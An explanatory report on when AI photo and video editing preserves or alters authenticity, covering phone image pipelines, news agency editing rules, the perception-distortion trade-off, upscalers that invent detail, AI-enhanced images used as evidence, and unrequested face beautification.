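# When AI editing tools should preserve or change how real photos and videos look

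## What editing tools change and what authentic can mean

Photo and video editing tools are programs that alter a recording during or after capture. People retouched photographs in the darkroom long before programs such as Adobe Photoshop moved that work to the screen. With artificial intelligence, much of the editing now happens automatically, inside the phone or on the servers of the platform that shows the picture, and users can replace part of a picture by typing what should be there instead. This report covers authentic media, meaning photos and videos that began with a camera pointed at something real. It does not cover pictures that a model generates from scratch or sexual deepfakes, which raise other problems.

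Most people would accept that an edited photo can still be authentic, but only up to a point. That point is hard to find, partly because "authentic" covers several requirements that an edit can meet or fail separately, and partly because a modern camera does a good deal of editing before anyone sees the picture.

### From the sensor to the viewer

When someone photographs a friend across a restaurant table at night, the phone's small sensor gathers little light, so its signal is noisy. Each pixel sits behind a colour filter and measures only red, green or blue. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes how the phone's image signal processor, a specialised chip, handles these measurements. The chip reduces the noise, then fills in the two colours each pixel did not measure by interpolating from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), so two of every three colour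 values in the picture are estimates. It corrects the white balance, so that the tablecloth does not come out orange under the lamp, and fits the colours into a standard range. It then adjusts brightness and contrast, often differently in different parts of the frame (tone mapping), and compresses the result into a JPEG. All of this happens before the user opens an editing app.

Phones also rarely rely on one exposure. In burst photography, the camera takes several frames in quick succession and merges them into one cleaner image. According to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), a typical burst has two to eight frames, and the image goes through a dozen or more processing steps between sensor and screen. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey, covers the features that phone makers have built on top of this: low-light modes, zoom that depends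 partly on upscaling (estimating missing pixels to produce a higher-resolution image), and artificial background blur that imitates a large lens. Some camera apps smooth faces or whiten teeth without the user asking, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for a general audience.

The uploader, meaning the person who gives a photo or video to a tool or platform, might then open the restaurant picture in an editing app, crop it, brighten it, and type "remove the man at the next table". Removing the man is generative editing, in which a model synthesises new pixels. When the uploader posts the picture, the platform resizes and recompresses it. Some services go further with what this reference calls platform-side processing, as YouTube did when it altered some Shorts, its short videos. The viewer's screen may also sharpen the image or shift its colours again. By then, software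 from several companies has processed the friend's face, and the person who took the picture probably could not list the changes.

### Sorting the edits

Two questions bring some order to all this: who started the change, and what it touches.

| What the change touches | The user asks for it | The tool suggests it | It happens automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Saving a smaller copy | An offer to shrink a video before sending | Recompression after upload |
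| Tone and colour | Moving a brightness slider | A one-tap correction | Tone mapping in the phone |
| Detail | Running a denoiser on an old clip | A prompt to sharpen a blurred shot | Noise reduction in the phone |
| A person's features | Retouching a spot | A proposed portrait filter | Face smoothing by the camera app |
| Events shown | Erasing a bystander | A group shot assembled from several frames | Several moments merged into one frame |

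The columns mostly concern consent, and the rows faithfulness. Automatic changes aren't inherently worse than requested ones. Nobody needs to approve each recompression, and a user can deliberately request an edit that falsifies what happened. The rows also overlap more than they appear to. Darkening a background far enough makes a person standing in it disappear, so an edit to tone becomes an edit to events. A denoiser that removes freckles along with sensor noise changes a person's features, even though its maker sold it as a tool for detail. The industry calls most of these edits enhancement, which means an edit intended to improve how a recording looks or sounds without changing what it shows. A given tool may still change what the recording shows, despite that intention.

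The uploader, the person shown (who may be someone else) and the viewer all have a stake in the result. In the restaurant picture, the uploader may want to remove the stranger and smooth the friend's skin. The friend may dislike having her face altered, or may like the result and mind only that nobody asked her. Viewers in a group chat will hardly care about either change. But if a dispute arises later about who was in the restaurant that evening, the viewer will need the part of the picture that the uploader removed.

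### Four kinds of faithfulness

A picture is faithful to the scene if it shows what was in front of the camera, roughly as someone standing there could have seen it. It is faithful to the sensor data if everything in it comes from light the camera recorded. It is faithful to how a person looks if people who know the person would accept it as showing what they look like in general, not only on the day it was taken. It is faithful to the maker's intent if it keeps the choices its maker made, including those that had nothing to do with accuracy.

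A photo can easily be faithful to the sensor data without matching what anyone at the scene saw. On a dark beach, a phone in night mode can gather light for several seconds and produce a picture of a blue sky over yellow sand. The picture is made entirely from recorded light, but the person holding the phone saw mostly grey and black.

Retouching a temporary spot on a friend's chin departs from both the scene and the sensor data, since the spot was there and the camera recorded it. The friend may still reasonably say that the retouched picture looks more like her. That argument would not apply to a scar, which is part of how she looks every day.

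A musician might film a video on an old VHS camcorder because she wants the grain and smeared colour. If an automatic denoiser cleans up the footage, the room may look closer to how it did in life, but the edit has removed the look she chose the camera for.

Newsrooms face the same conflict. GeekWire, an American technology news site, described a debate among its journalists over an AI-enhanced photo of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on stage. One argument in favour was that the tool had made the photo more truthful, because removing the pixelation made Altman look more as he had in the room. This argument puts fidelity to the scene above fidelity to the sensor data. It may have been correct in this case, but a reader could not check it. Readers have some reason to believe facial detail that comes from the sensor, but when a model supplies the detail, they have to trust whoever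 compared the result with the real Altman.

### Walton's argument and the missing original

Why should it matter whether detail comes from the sensor? The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, who held that people literally see things through photographs, much as they see them through a telescope or in a mirror. The argument goes roughly like this:

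1. Part of what it is to see a thing is to have visual experiences that the thing causes mechanically. Had the thing been different, the experience would have been different too, whatever anybody believed about it.
2. A photograph depends on its scene in this mechanical way. A stranger who crosses the back of the shot turns up in the picture even if the photographer never noticed him.
3. The viewer's experience depends mechanically on the photograph, so the whole chain from object to viewer bypasses anyone's beliefs.
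4. A painting's chain runs through the painter, who puts in what she takes to be there. If she hallucinates a dog, the canvas gets a dog.
5. So viewers see objects through photographs and do not see them through paintings. Walton's word for this property is "transparent".

Walton added a further condition, that mistakes about a picture must resemble the mistakes people make when looking at the things themselves. He needed it because a machine could also print verbal descriptions of whatever stood in front of it, and nobody sees a house by reading the word. Photographs meet the condition, but descriptions don't, since a reader may take "house" for "hearse", which look alike only as words. *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022) applies this to image generators. Midjourney reliably returned a likeness of Marx for the prompt "Karl Marx", but the change in spelling to "Karl Marks" produced a street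 scene, a jar of ointment and a scruffy man in glasses. Something similar holds when a model fills in part of a real photo from a typed instruction, since what appears there depends on the words.

Many philosophers reject the claim about literal seeing. In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin start from Walton's proposal and offer a rival explanation of why photographs are better evidence than drawings. The dispute about seeing matters little for judging edits, where the useful part of the argument is the second premise, about dependence on the scene.

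A serious objection to that premise is that every photograph is already an interpretation, so there is no untouched original for an edit to depart from. Benovsky (2011) develops this objection in *Three Kinds of Realism About Photographs*. Taking a photograph requires settling the aperture, shutter speed and focal length, and no setting is more normal than another. A very long exposure of a crowded street, for example, shows an empty street because the people moved too much to register. Someone must also settle the contrast and colour when developing a negative or a digital raw file. In Benovsky's view, automation leaves these decisions to whoever programmed the camera. All this applies to film as well as digital photography, so there was no untouched original in the film era either. Phones add more decisions of the same kind when they merge frames and interpolate colours.

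The reply seriously weakens the view Hopkins defends in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, that what people see in a traditional photograph is guaranteed to be true to the facts, provided everything works as it should. The empty street is hard to reconcile with this view, since nothing in the camera malfunctioned.

It does less damage to the idea of dependence. Suppose the phone's settings and software stayed the same but the scene changed. If the friend in the restaurant had worn a green scarf instead of a red one, the finished photo would show a green scarf, even after demosaicing and tone mapping. The programmer's decisions affect how any scene turns into a picture, but the programmer had no beliefs about this friend or her scarf. The patch of wall that a model painted over the stranger is different. If he had worn a hat, or if two people had been there, the patch would look much the same,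 so that part of the picture no longer depends on what was there. Abell, another philosopher of pictures, notes that someone can sever a photograph's dependence on its object by painting over the photograph.

Plenty of edits fall in between. After heavy face smoothing, the picture still depends on the shape of the person's jaw but no longer on their freckles. When a number plate is upscaled, its length may come from the real plate and its digits from the model, a kind of invented detail the next section covers. The "no untouched original" reply therefore makes the distinction a matter of degree, which can vary within a picture, but does not eliminate it.

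Benovsky reaches a similar view, that photographs are partly transparent. They are usually reliable about what exists but often unreliable about what it is like. A portrait shot at 16 millimetres is good evidence that there was a woman but poor evidence of the size of her nose. Generative editing can break this rule of thumb by adding a person who was never present. A group shot assembled from several frames breaks it more subtly, because every smile in it existed, but perhaps no two at the same moment.

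### What news agencies allow

News agencies have had to turn this matter of degree into rules that a picture editor can apply on deadline. The most public test came on Sunday 10 March 2024, when Kensington Palace issued a photo of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was her first official picture since abdominal surgery in January, and rumours about her health were already circulating. *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024) reported almost 50 million views on X by the end of the day. People soon noticed that Princess Charlotte's sleeve did not line up with her hand. The Associated Press (AP), Agence France-Presse (AFP), Reuters and Getty Images withdrew the picture that evening. The British agency PA Media asked the palace for an explanation, got none and withdrew the picture on Monday morning (Tobitt, 2024, *Kate apologises after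 five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo*). The princess then apologised and said that she did "occasionally experiment with editing".

The Conversation counted at least eight inconsistencies. Two were patches of unnatural blur, and five looked like they were made with Photoshop's clone stamp, which copies one part of an image over another. The inconsistencies could have come from her harmlessly removing distractions or from combining several frames. Royal sources spoke of "minor adjustments". AP said there was no suggestion that the image was fake, but withdrew it because it did not meet AP's standards. AP did not have to show that anyone had been misled about the scene.

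The Associated Press sets out some of the more detailed standards in *Telling the Story*. It permits cropping, dodging and burning (lightening or darkening small areas), conversion to greyscale, removal of sensor dust, and normal toning, all kept to the minimum needed for accurate reproduction. It forbids digitally blurring a background, removing red eye, and changing colour or contrast enough to substantially alter the scene. For sound, it permits reducing noise on a telephone line if no content is lost. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* adds that AP staff may not use generative AI to add or remove any element.

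AP's rule against removing red-eye puts the sensor data ahead of both the scene and the person's looks, since the flash produced the red pupils and nobody in the room saw them. Getty still allowed red-eye removal in March 2024, according to the University of South Wales' *How news organisations decide whether a photo is ‘too edited’*. Reuters permits no additions or deletions and limits the cloning tool to dust, but it leans towards the scene on colour. In the guidance that CBS News reproduced, its editors adjust colour balance to match what the natural eye would see. AFP's rule focuses on the viewer, barring edits that give a misleading or false picture of events. These agencies agreed about the royal photo despite somewhat different ideas of what a photo should preserve and for whom.

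They differ more on AI tools. The German Press Agency, dpa (2026), bars its services from distributing any news photo or video generated or manipulated with AI. Getty Images' *Editorial Standards* prohibit AI post-production tools in editorial content, except for conventional retouching of staged portraits that doesn't change the facts about the subject. The standards don't specify whether a temporary spot on the skin counts as such a fact.

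World Press Photo, which runs a photojournalism contest, has gone furthest in writing down which edits are acceptable. Its *What counts as manipulation* allows AI denoising and automatic adjustments within limits, provided they neither introduce new information nor remove what the camera captured. This condition is close to Walton's dependence. Using AI enlarging tools or removing a physical mark from a body breaks this rule. Generative fill remains prohibited for the 2027 contest, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

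World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* admit smartphone pictures only if the photographer used the standard shooting mode. They exclude portrait mode, panoramas and HDR, which combines exposures to keep detail in both highlights and shadows. The rule is odd because the standard mode on many current phones also merges frames. It settles by convention which automatic processing counts as part of the camera, and some such convention is probably unavoidable.

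The same procedures require finalists to hand over the files as the camera recorded them. Those files are not untouched in Benovsky's sense, but a judge needs only an earlier version to compare with the later one. Kensington Palace said it would not release the unedited photo of the princess, so nobody outside could tell whether the picture had been tidied or composited. Four days after it appeared, Kindelan (2024), in *Kate Middleton photo fallout*, reported that AFP no longer considered the palace a trusted source.

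## When sharpening and upscaling invent detail

Anyone who has the camera's original file can usually tell that a stranger was painted out of a photo by comparing the two versions. Upscaled detail is harder to check this way. If the original shows a grey smudge and the upscaled version shows a number plate, the two may be consistent even if the plate is wrong, because many different plates would shrink to the same smudge.

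### Why many scenes fit one recording

Engineers often write a recording as

y = D(x) + n

where x is the scene in full detail, D is everything that loses detail on the way to the file (lens blur, a limited number of pixels, compression), n is noise, and y is the file itself. Sharpening and upscaling both start from y and estimate x.

Suppose a face near the back of a photo covers 16 by 16 pixels, and an app enlarges it to 128 by 128. Each colour channel goes from 256 measured values to 16,384 values, most of which were never measured. For simplicity, suppose also that D just averages every 8 by 8 block of the scene into one pixel. Each measured value then fixes the average of 64 pixels in the enlarged picture, but not how those pixels vary within the block. A medium-grey block might be evenly grey, or it might be pale skin with the dark edge of a pair of glasses running across it. The 256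 averages leave 16,128 values per channel undetermined, so the app has to get them from another source, and the noise makes even the averages uncertain.

Bicubic interpolation, a traditional method, fills in missing pixel values with a fixed formula that blends neighbouring pixels, so the result is smooth and soft. A learned upscaler fills them in using patterns from its training pictures. If dark smudges in the same position were usually eyebrows in those pictures, the enlarged face will probably have eyebrows. That guess is often good, but nothing in the low-resolution image can confirm it.

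When a phone takes a burst of frames and the user's hand shifts each one by a fraction of a pixel, each frame's pixels average slightly different parts of the scene. Software can use these differences to calculate some of the missing values, so an enlargement made from several frames may contain real detail that the software would have to invent if it had only one frame.

### The price of looking sharp

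Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that when a recording doesn't determine the scene, a restoration method generally can't maximize both accuracy and realism. They define distortion as the average difference between the output and the true image, by any chosen measure. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group match the statistics of real images, regardless of whether each output matches its own original. In practice, it depends on how often an ideal judge could tell outputs from real photos, and it is perfect if the judge does no better than chance.

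A single pixel can show the conflict. Suppose its true value is equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the recording contains no information about which it is.

- A method that always answers 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, so its mean squared error is 0.25. No other answer does better on average. But real pixels in this example are never grey, so the judge spots the output every time. Across a whole picture, this kind of hedging looks like blur.
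- A method that picks 0 or 1 at random is right half the time, with an error of 0, and wrong half the time, with an error of 1. Its mean squared error is 0.5. Its outputs look exactly like real pixels.

The sharp answer has twice the error of the blurred one. There are compromises in between, and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula for the best of them, which it credits to Freirich and colleagues. If E₀ is the smallest possible mean squared error, P is the statistical distance between outputs and real images, and P₀ is that distance for the most accurate method, the least achievable error is

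E = E₀ + (P₀ − P)²

for any P up to P₀. In the pixel example E₀ is 0.25 and P₀ is 0.5, so perfect realism (P = 0) gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, as before. Answering 0.25 or 0.75 at random gets halfway to realism and has an error of 0.3125. The first half of the journey therefore adds 0.0625 to the error and the second half adds 0.1875.

Choosing the single most likely image instead of averaging can also fail. Blau and Michaeli tested both methods on noisy grids of handwritten digits in which some squares were blank. Averaging gave blurry digits, while choosing the most likely image gave more and more blanks as the noise increased, presumably because no individual digit image was as common as a blank one.

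A sharpness score computed from the output alone can't distinguish a correct edge from an invented one. A platform that chooses its upscaler by such a score will therefore favour one that guesses at a sharp edge over one that averages the possibilities into a grey pixel. The best-known case of a platform altering clarity after upload is YouTube's processing of Shorts, which a later section covers.

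Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, ran an experiment close to this. They retrained an upscaler, SeeSR, to keep its pixel errors low, and in some runs added a reward based on MUSIQ, an automatic rating of how good a picture looks. They scored the outputs for invented detail from 1 (severe) to 5 (little or none). The score was 3.65 without the MUSIQ reward and 3.38 with a small one. With a larger reward it fell to 1.61, while the MUSIQ rating rose from 44 to 75. PSNR, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, hardly changed, so an engineer checking only PSNR and MUSIQ would have concluded that the reward greatly improved the images with almost no loss of accuracy.

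The damage was avoidable. When the researchers rewarded the model for preserving the picture's content, as represented by another network, it reached a MUSIQ rating of 73 with an invention score of 3.61. The theorem limits how accurate and realistic a method can be at the same time, but a method that is still some way from that limit can improve both.

Eric Yang, the head of Topaz Labs, which makes these tools, described the trade-off as a spectrum in an interview with Documentary, a magazine about non-fiction film. He said high-fidelity tools generally give less detail, while newer diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, can give a lot of detail but often lose fidelity. He recommended the high-fidelity tools for archival footage.

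### From PULSE and the moon to current upscalers

*PULSE* (2020) searched the faces that an image generator could produce for one that would shrink to the pixels supplied. When users gave it a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man. That face did fit the pixels, but so did many others, and the generator and the search determined which one came out.

In March 2023 a Reddit user shrank and blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a monitor in a dark room, and photographed the monitor with a Samsung phone. The phone's picture had crisp craters that were not on the screen. Samsung explained that its camera software recognises the moon and uses a learned model to enhance its detail. The moon's detail is unusually easy to predict because the moon always turns nearly the same side towards the Earth, so the added craters may have been roughly accurate. They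 still misrepresented the blurred image in front of the camera.

Faces and street signs vary far more, and researchers have since measured how upscalers handle them. The usual method is to degrade a sharp photo, upscale the degraded copy and compare the result with the original. Ren and colleagues did this with about 3,000 crops, enlarging each fourfold. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each output for invented detail. To check those scores, 11 people rated 276 of the outputs, and GPT-4o's scores differed from their average about as much as individual raters' scores did.

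| Method | MUSIQ rating (higher looks better) | Invention score (5 = little or none) |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 19.9 | 4.67 |
| Swin2SR | 44.4 | 3.38 |
| StableSR | 65.9 | 3.36 |
| SeeSR | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| PASD | 65.5 | 2.54 |

Bicubic interpolation looked worst but invented the least detail. Among the generative methods (the last three), though, PASD invented more detail than SeeSR and still looked slightly worse. The researchers, several of whom worked at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, wrote that such models "cannot be trusted to output acceptable details" for digital zoom on phones.

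Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, asked people the simpler question of whether upscaling had changed a picture's content. At least 12 people compared each of 723 upscaled pictures with its original. They mostly agreed, so for a typical picture either nearly everyone or hardly anyone saw a change. In one output, a man on a quad bike had become a parakeet. SeeSR did poorly here too, which the researchers attribute to its captioning the small image before enlarging it. When the caption is wrong, the model draws the wrong thing. The researchers picked pictures to cover the whole range from faithful to unfaithful, so the results don't show how often a phone user would see such changes.

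A newer test by Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, suggests that the standard measures are poor at catching subtler inventions. Six generative upscalers enlarged 90 photos from 128 to 512 pixels a side, and 200 people rated the 540 results for invented, lost or altered content, ignoring sharpness. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.16 for PSNR, −0.01 for MUSIQ and 0.28 for the best existing measure, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The researchers' own method, which asks a vision-language model questions about both pictures and compares how well each picture supports the answers, reached 0.62.

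Rocafort and colleagues had found much higher correlations, up to 0.81, for some measures that compare an output with its original. The choice of pictures probably explains the gap. Their set included blurry outputs and large changes, which are easier for a formula to detect than a distorted digit in an otherwise crisp picture.

Ryou and colleagues also used a fast version of their score to retrain one of the upscalers, VOSR. On one set of photos, the fast score for VOSR's invented detail fell from 0.93 to 0.64, and its MUSIQ rating rose slightly. This is encouraging, but training a model to improve a score tends to improve that score in particular, and the slower, question-based version of the score fell only from 1.02 to 0.95.

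People notice errors soonest in text and faces. In *TEXTS-Diff* (2026), text-reading software scored between 0.37 and 0.39 for accuracy on real photos processed by three common upscalers. *GLYPH-SR* (2025) gives the example of a sign that came out as "EANK OF ENUNAL". More false text appears as the input gets worse. On the most degraded images in *TGSR* (2026), the precision of the recognised text was about 28 per cent, and a method designed to keep text faithful raised it to 49 per cent.

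*AlbumVSR* (Du, Wang and Chan, 2026) restored heavily degraded video clips of 91 people and used face-recognition software to compare the restored faces with the true ones. The average similarity was 0.586, where 1 is a perfect match, and rose to 0.670 when the model also had an album of photos of the same person. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) reported an average of 0.71 for pairs of photos of one person taken in different settings, and 0.04 for photos of different people. The two studies used different pictures, so the comparison is loose, but a restored frame should match its own original better than a photo of the same person taken in a different setting does.

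### Enhanced images as evidence

In 2021 a bystander in Washington State filmed about ten seconds of a shooting on an iPhone. The state charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a version of the video that a videographer had enhanced with Topaz Video AI, made by Yang's company, and Adobe Premiere Pro. The judge refused to allow it on 29 March 2024. In *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it believed this was the first ruling on whether to admit such video.

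Resch describes the hearing in *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The videographer didn't know what videos the model had been trained on, or whether it was generative. The state's forensic analyst testified that the tool had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, adding information that was not in the original and removing some of the original information. Washington courts admit a novel technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it. The judge held that those experts were forensic video analysts, not the film-makers who use the tool every day. The analysts had not reviewed the tool or been able to reproduce its results. The judge said the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened". The jury saw only the original recording and convicted Puloka.

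The 16-fold increase in pixels is perhaps the least important part of the case. Bicubic interpolation would have added just as many, and forensic analysts accept it because anyone can repeat the calculation and see where each value came from. The judge needed to find only that nobody could show which details in the enhanced video were true, not that any particular detail was false. As a trial court's decision, the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Resch knew of no published American decision that had gone the other way. Yang himself told Documentary that enhancement synthesises detail and does not "find" it, and urged caution with evidence.

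Images on social media get no such hearing. On 7 January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and people on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask. According to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the face Grok invented spread along with the name Steve Grove. Angry messages reached at least two men of that name who had nothing to do with the shooting, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. It was unclear at the time where the name came from. Cooper and Farid say that somebody ran the invented face through a reverse image search.

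Removing a mask is generative editing, and it is the extreme case of the equation, since the file contains no measured values for the skin under the cloth. To test how well current tools fill the gap, Cooper and Farid cut the lower half off 400 faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them, with a smaller test of Grok on 80. Average similarity to the real face was 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.51 for Grok. They also removed real masks from photos of 91 US senators, where the average was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. The completed faces resemble the right person far more than a stranger would, because the eyes and forehead are real, but they work poorly for searches. With a threshold loose enough to match one pair of strangers in 100, 6 to 8 per cent of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits, and a search of a million faces would return about 10,000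 wrong people. With a threshold strict enough to match only one pair of strangers in a million, about half the senators failed to match.

Later the same month, immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Someone enhanced a frame of the blurry footage, and the result spread widely. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) noted that in the image, one agent was missing his head and hands, and a leg had merged into a gun on the ground. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the image on the Senate floor. His office said that staff had not noticed the editing and regretted the mistake, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). Some people used the same image to claim that Pretti was holding a weapon, but the verified footage showed that it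 was a phone.

An obvious fault, such as a headless man, at least warns viewers that an image may be wrong. The AI-edited portrait of Pretti aired by the cable channel MS NOW had no such fault. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reported that the channel had taken it from the internet without realising that someone had altered it. Enhancement can also cast doubt on a correct identification. Cooper and Farid recall that after the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, people questioned whether police had arrested the right man because his mugshot didn't match a circulating surveillance photo, which was an enhanced version with largely invented features.

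### Is it harmless if the meaning stays the same?

People rarely enhance holiday videos for use as evidence in court, so it is reasonable to argue that invented detail does no harm if it doesn't change the meaning. Rocafort and colleagues accept a version of this argument for grass, sweater texture and strands of hair, where many different details would serve equally well and viewers comparing the two versions barely notice a change.

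Any plausible face in a concert crowd will do for someone who posts the picture to show that the stadium was full, but someone checking whether a missing friend was there cares only about that face. *Identity-Aware Deep Face Hallucination via Adversarial Face Verification* (2019) cites a finding that reliable identification needs a face somewhere between 32 and 64 pixels a side, while faces in surveillance video may be 20 pixels a side or smaller. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods tend to make up faces when they enlarge an image more than eightfold.

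Enhancement can, however, help recognition software. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025), it raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points on faces that the researchers had degraded artificially. Enhancement can invent detail and still improve accuracy, because a blurred face can still hold enough information to distinguish people, in a form that the software handles badly, and enhancement may make that information usable. But the researchers recommended testing real forensic images next, and even if average accuracy rises, someone can still be misidentified because they resemble a sharp but wrong face.

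No change to the characters on a number plate is harmless, because even one wrong character points to another car. The defence leads to the right conclusion here, but only for someone who knows the true plate. A tool that has only the blurred version can't check whether it has changed the meaning. The safest option is to leave the plate unreadable, so viewers can see that the information is missing.

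A student watching a video guitar lesson may want to see which string the teacher's finger is pressing and how far it bends the string sideways. An upscaler that turns a bent, vibrating string into a clean straight one removes the bend the student was looking for. Most other viewers won't care if the string is straightened or made a little brighter, and a reviewer who doesn't play guitar would probably judge the picture unchanged.

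So the defence works for textures that nobody is likely to look to for information, but it fails as a general rule, because the importance of a detail depends on what a viewer wants to know, perhaps long after the edit. A more workable rule would be that enhancement shouldn't make a detail look more certain than the recording supports. A tool could then invent grass freely but would have to be much more careful with faces, writing and hands.

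### The reply from compression

Platforms can fairly reply that if viewers accept compression, they should also accept a model that puts some plausible detail back. Platforms already compress nearly every upload, which removes detail, smears texture and adds blocky edges that were never in the scene. Du and colleagues list compression among the things that can erase the cues people use to recognise a face.

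The reply is right that the choice is seldom between an enhanced file and a perfect one, but it is weaker on how the errors differ. Ordinary compression damage mostly looks like damage, so a viewer who sees blocks where a face should be knows not to rely on the face. An upscaler given the same blocks may return a clean face, which removes that warning.

Compression can also introduce false detail. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox scanners were swapping digits in scanned documents because their compression saved space by reusing patches that looked alike. The scans looked crisp even where the numbers were wrong. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes that researchers have extended the perception-distortion trade-off to lossy compression. A compression method designed to look realistic at very small file sizes therefore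 involves the same trade-off between blur and guesswork as an upscaler, and deserves the same suspicion.

Compression also saves storage and makes files load faster, a justification that invented detail lacks. If a platform still has the user's uploaded file, sending viewers a less compressed copy is a better way to restore lost detail than having a model estimate it, though the platform would have to pay for the extra bandwidth.

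## Unrequested changes to faces, skin and bodies

An upscaler has to make up facial detail when the file contains too little of it. Generative editors also change faces that are already sharp and well lit. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, an article for the British edition of Marie Claire, Smith (2026) wrote that she had asked only for a dog, but the photo came back with changes to her smile, teeth, cheekbones, skin and eyebrows.

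Beautification is an edit that moves a person's face, skin or body towards a standard of attractiveness. Smith's new face looks beautified, but she didn't choose the change, and quite possibly nobody at the company that made the tool did either. Beautification is chosen when the user turns it on, as when someone films herself with TikTok's Bold Glamour filter, and default when the maker of the phone or app has already turned it on. Identity drift is an unrequested change to features that others use to recognise or classify a person, such as face shape, skin tone or scars. It is usually a by-product of another edit. A user who discovers default beautification can look for the setting and switch it off, but identity drift has no setting because nobody designed it.

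People often can't tell whether a camera smoothed their skin by accident or because its maker left a beauty mode on. In 2018, new iPhones smoothed users' skin through Smart HDR, a feature for balancing bright and dark areas. Apple called this a bug and reversed it, according to the University of Sydney's *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*.

Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes skin grow too fast and blister easily. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reported that a workplace newsletter had printed a photo of her with smoothed skin and without the redness and hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange the newsletter's images, not to change how anybody looked. The design company Canva said that it does not automatically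 retouch photos and was looking into the incident. The cause is still unknown, but a layout tool may have redrawn the picture, or a colleague may have applied a filter without mentioning it.

Morgan said AI could erase in seconds the hospital appointments and bullying she had been through. Her condition is permanent, so the argument for retouching temporary spots doesn't apply. BBC Wales separately tested five AI tools on photos of people with visible differences, but its testers asked for the edits.

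### How a beauty filter works

A conventional beauty filter runs through the same few steps for every photo or video frame:

1. It finds the face and places landmarks on it, which are numbered points at the corners of the eyes, along the jaw and so on. MediaPipe, a widely used toolkit, places 478 of them.
2. It warps the face. The landmarks form a mesh of small triangles, and when the filter moves some of the points, it stretches or squeezes the pixels in each triangle to fit. Moving the jawline points inwards makes the face slimmer.
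3. It smooths the skin. The filter marks out the skin, leaving the eyes, eyebrows and lips alone, and replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour.
4. It blends the result with the original. If x is an original pixel, s is the altered one and a is the strength the user has chosen, the output is (1 − a)x + as.

The third step can't distinguish a spot from a freckle, because it works on contrast. Suppose the filter averages pixels that differ by up to 20 levels of brightness on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A freckle 10 levels darker than the cheek around it will fade, while a mole 60 levels darker will remain. A pale scar disappears for the same reason as the freckle.

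Newer filters do some or all of this with a neural network trained on pairs of faces before and after retouching. The network learns to make the changes the retouchers usually made. If they usually removed birthmarks, the network will too, even though nobody wrote an instruction to remove them.

A filter that applies the same change to every face should make faces more alike. *OpenFilter* (2022) tested this on FairFace, a public collection of face photos chosen for its diversity, using six face-recognition models to measure the distances between pairs of faces before and after they were beautified. *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) summarised the results for eight popular Instagram filters: the faces became more alike, but recognition software identified people as well as before. Software that checks whether an edited face still belongs to the same person can therefore fail to detect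 that the face has moved towards a common ideal.

### Why adding a dog can change a face

A beauty filter starts from the photo's pixels, but many generative editors first convert the photo into a compressed set of numbers. The model then builds a new picture from noise, guided by those numbers and the typed instruction, and converts the result back into pixels. Every pixel is new, including the ones that look unchanged. The face still resembles the original only because the model has learned that parts the user didn't mention should usually stay similar.

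Compression easily loses details such as pores, faint scars and the exact shape of an eyelid. The model replaces them with details that are likely based on its training pictures, much as an upscaler does. If many of those pictures were retouched or showed people wearing makeup, the skin it generates will probably be smoother than the user's own.

*Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) measured unrequested changes in five current commercial configurations: two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3. The task was to preview cosmetic surgery on 15 synthetic faces, either tightening the jaw and neck or reshaping the nose. The main failure was "generic beautification", meaning smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes. Every request therefore included an instruction not to smooth skin, remove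 wrinkles or apply a beauty filter, but the editors still altered parts of the face they should have left alone. On a standard scale of colour difference, the median change was 6.6 in the area the request covered and 3.1 in a protected area around the forehead and eyes.

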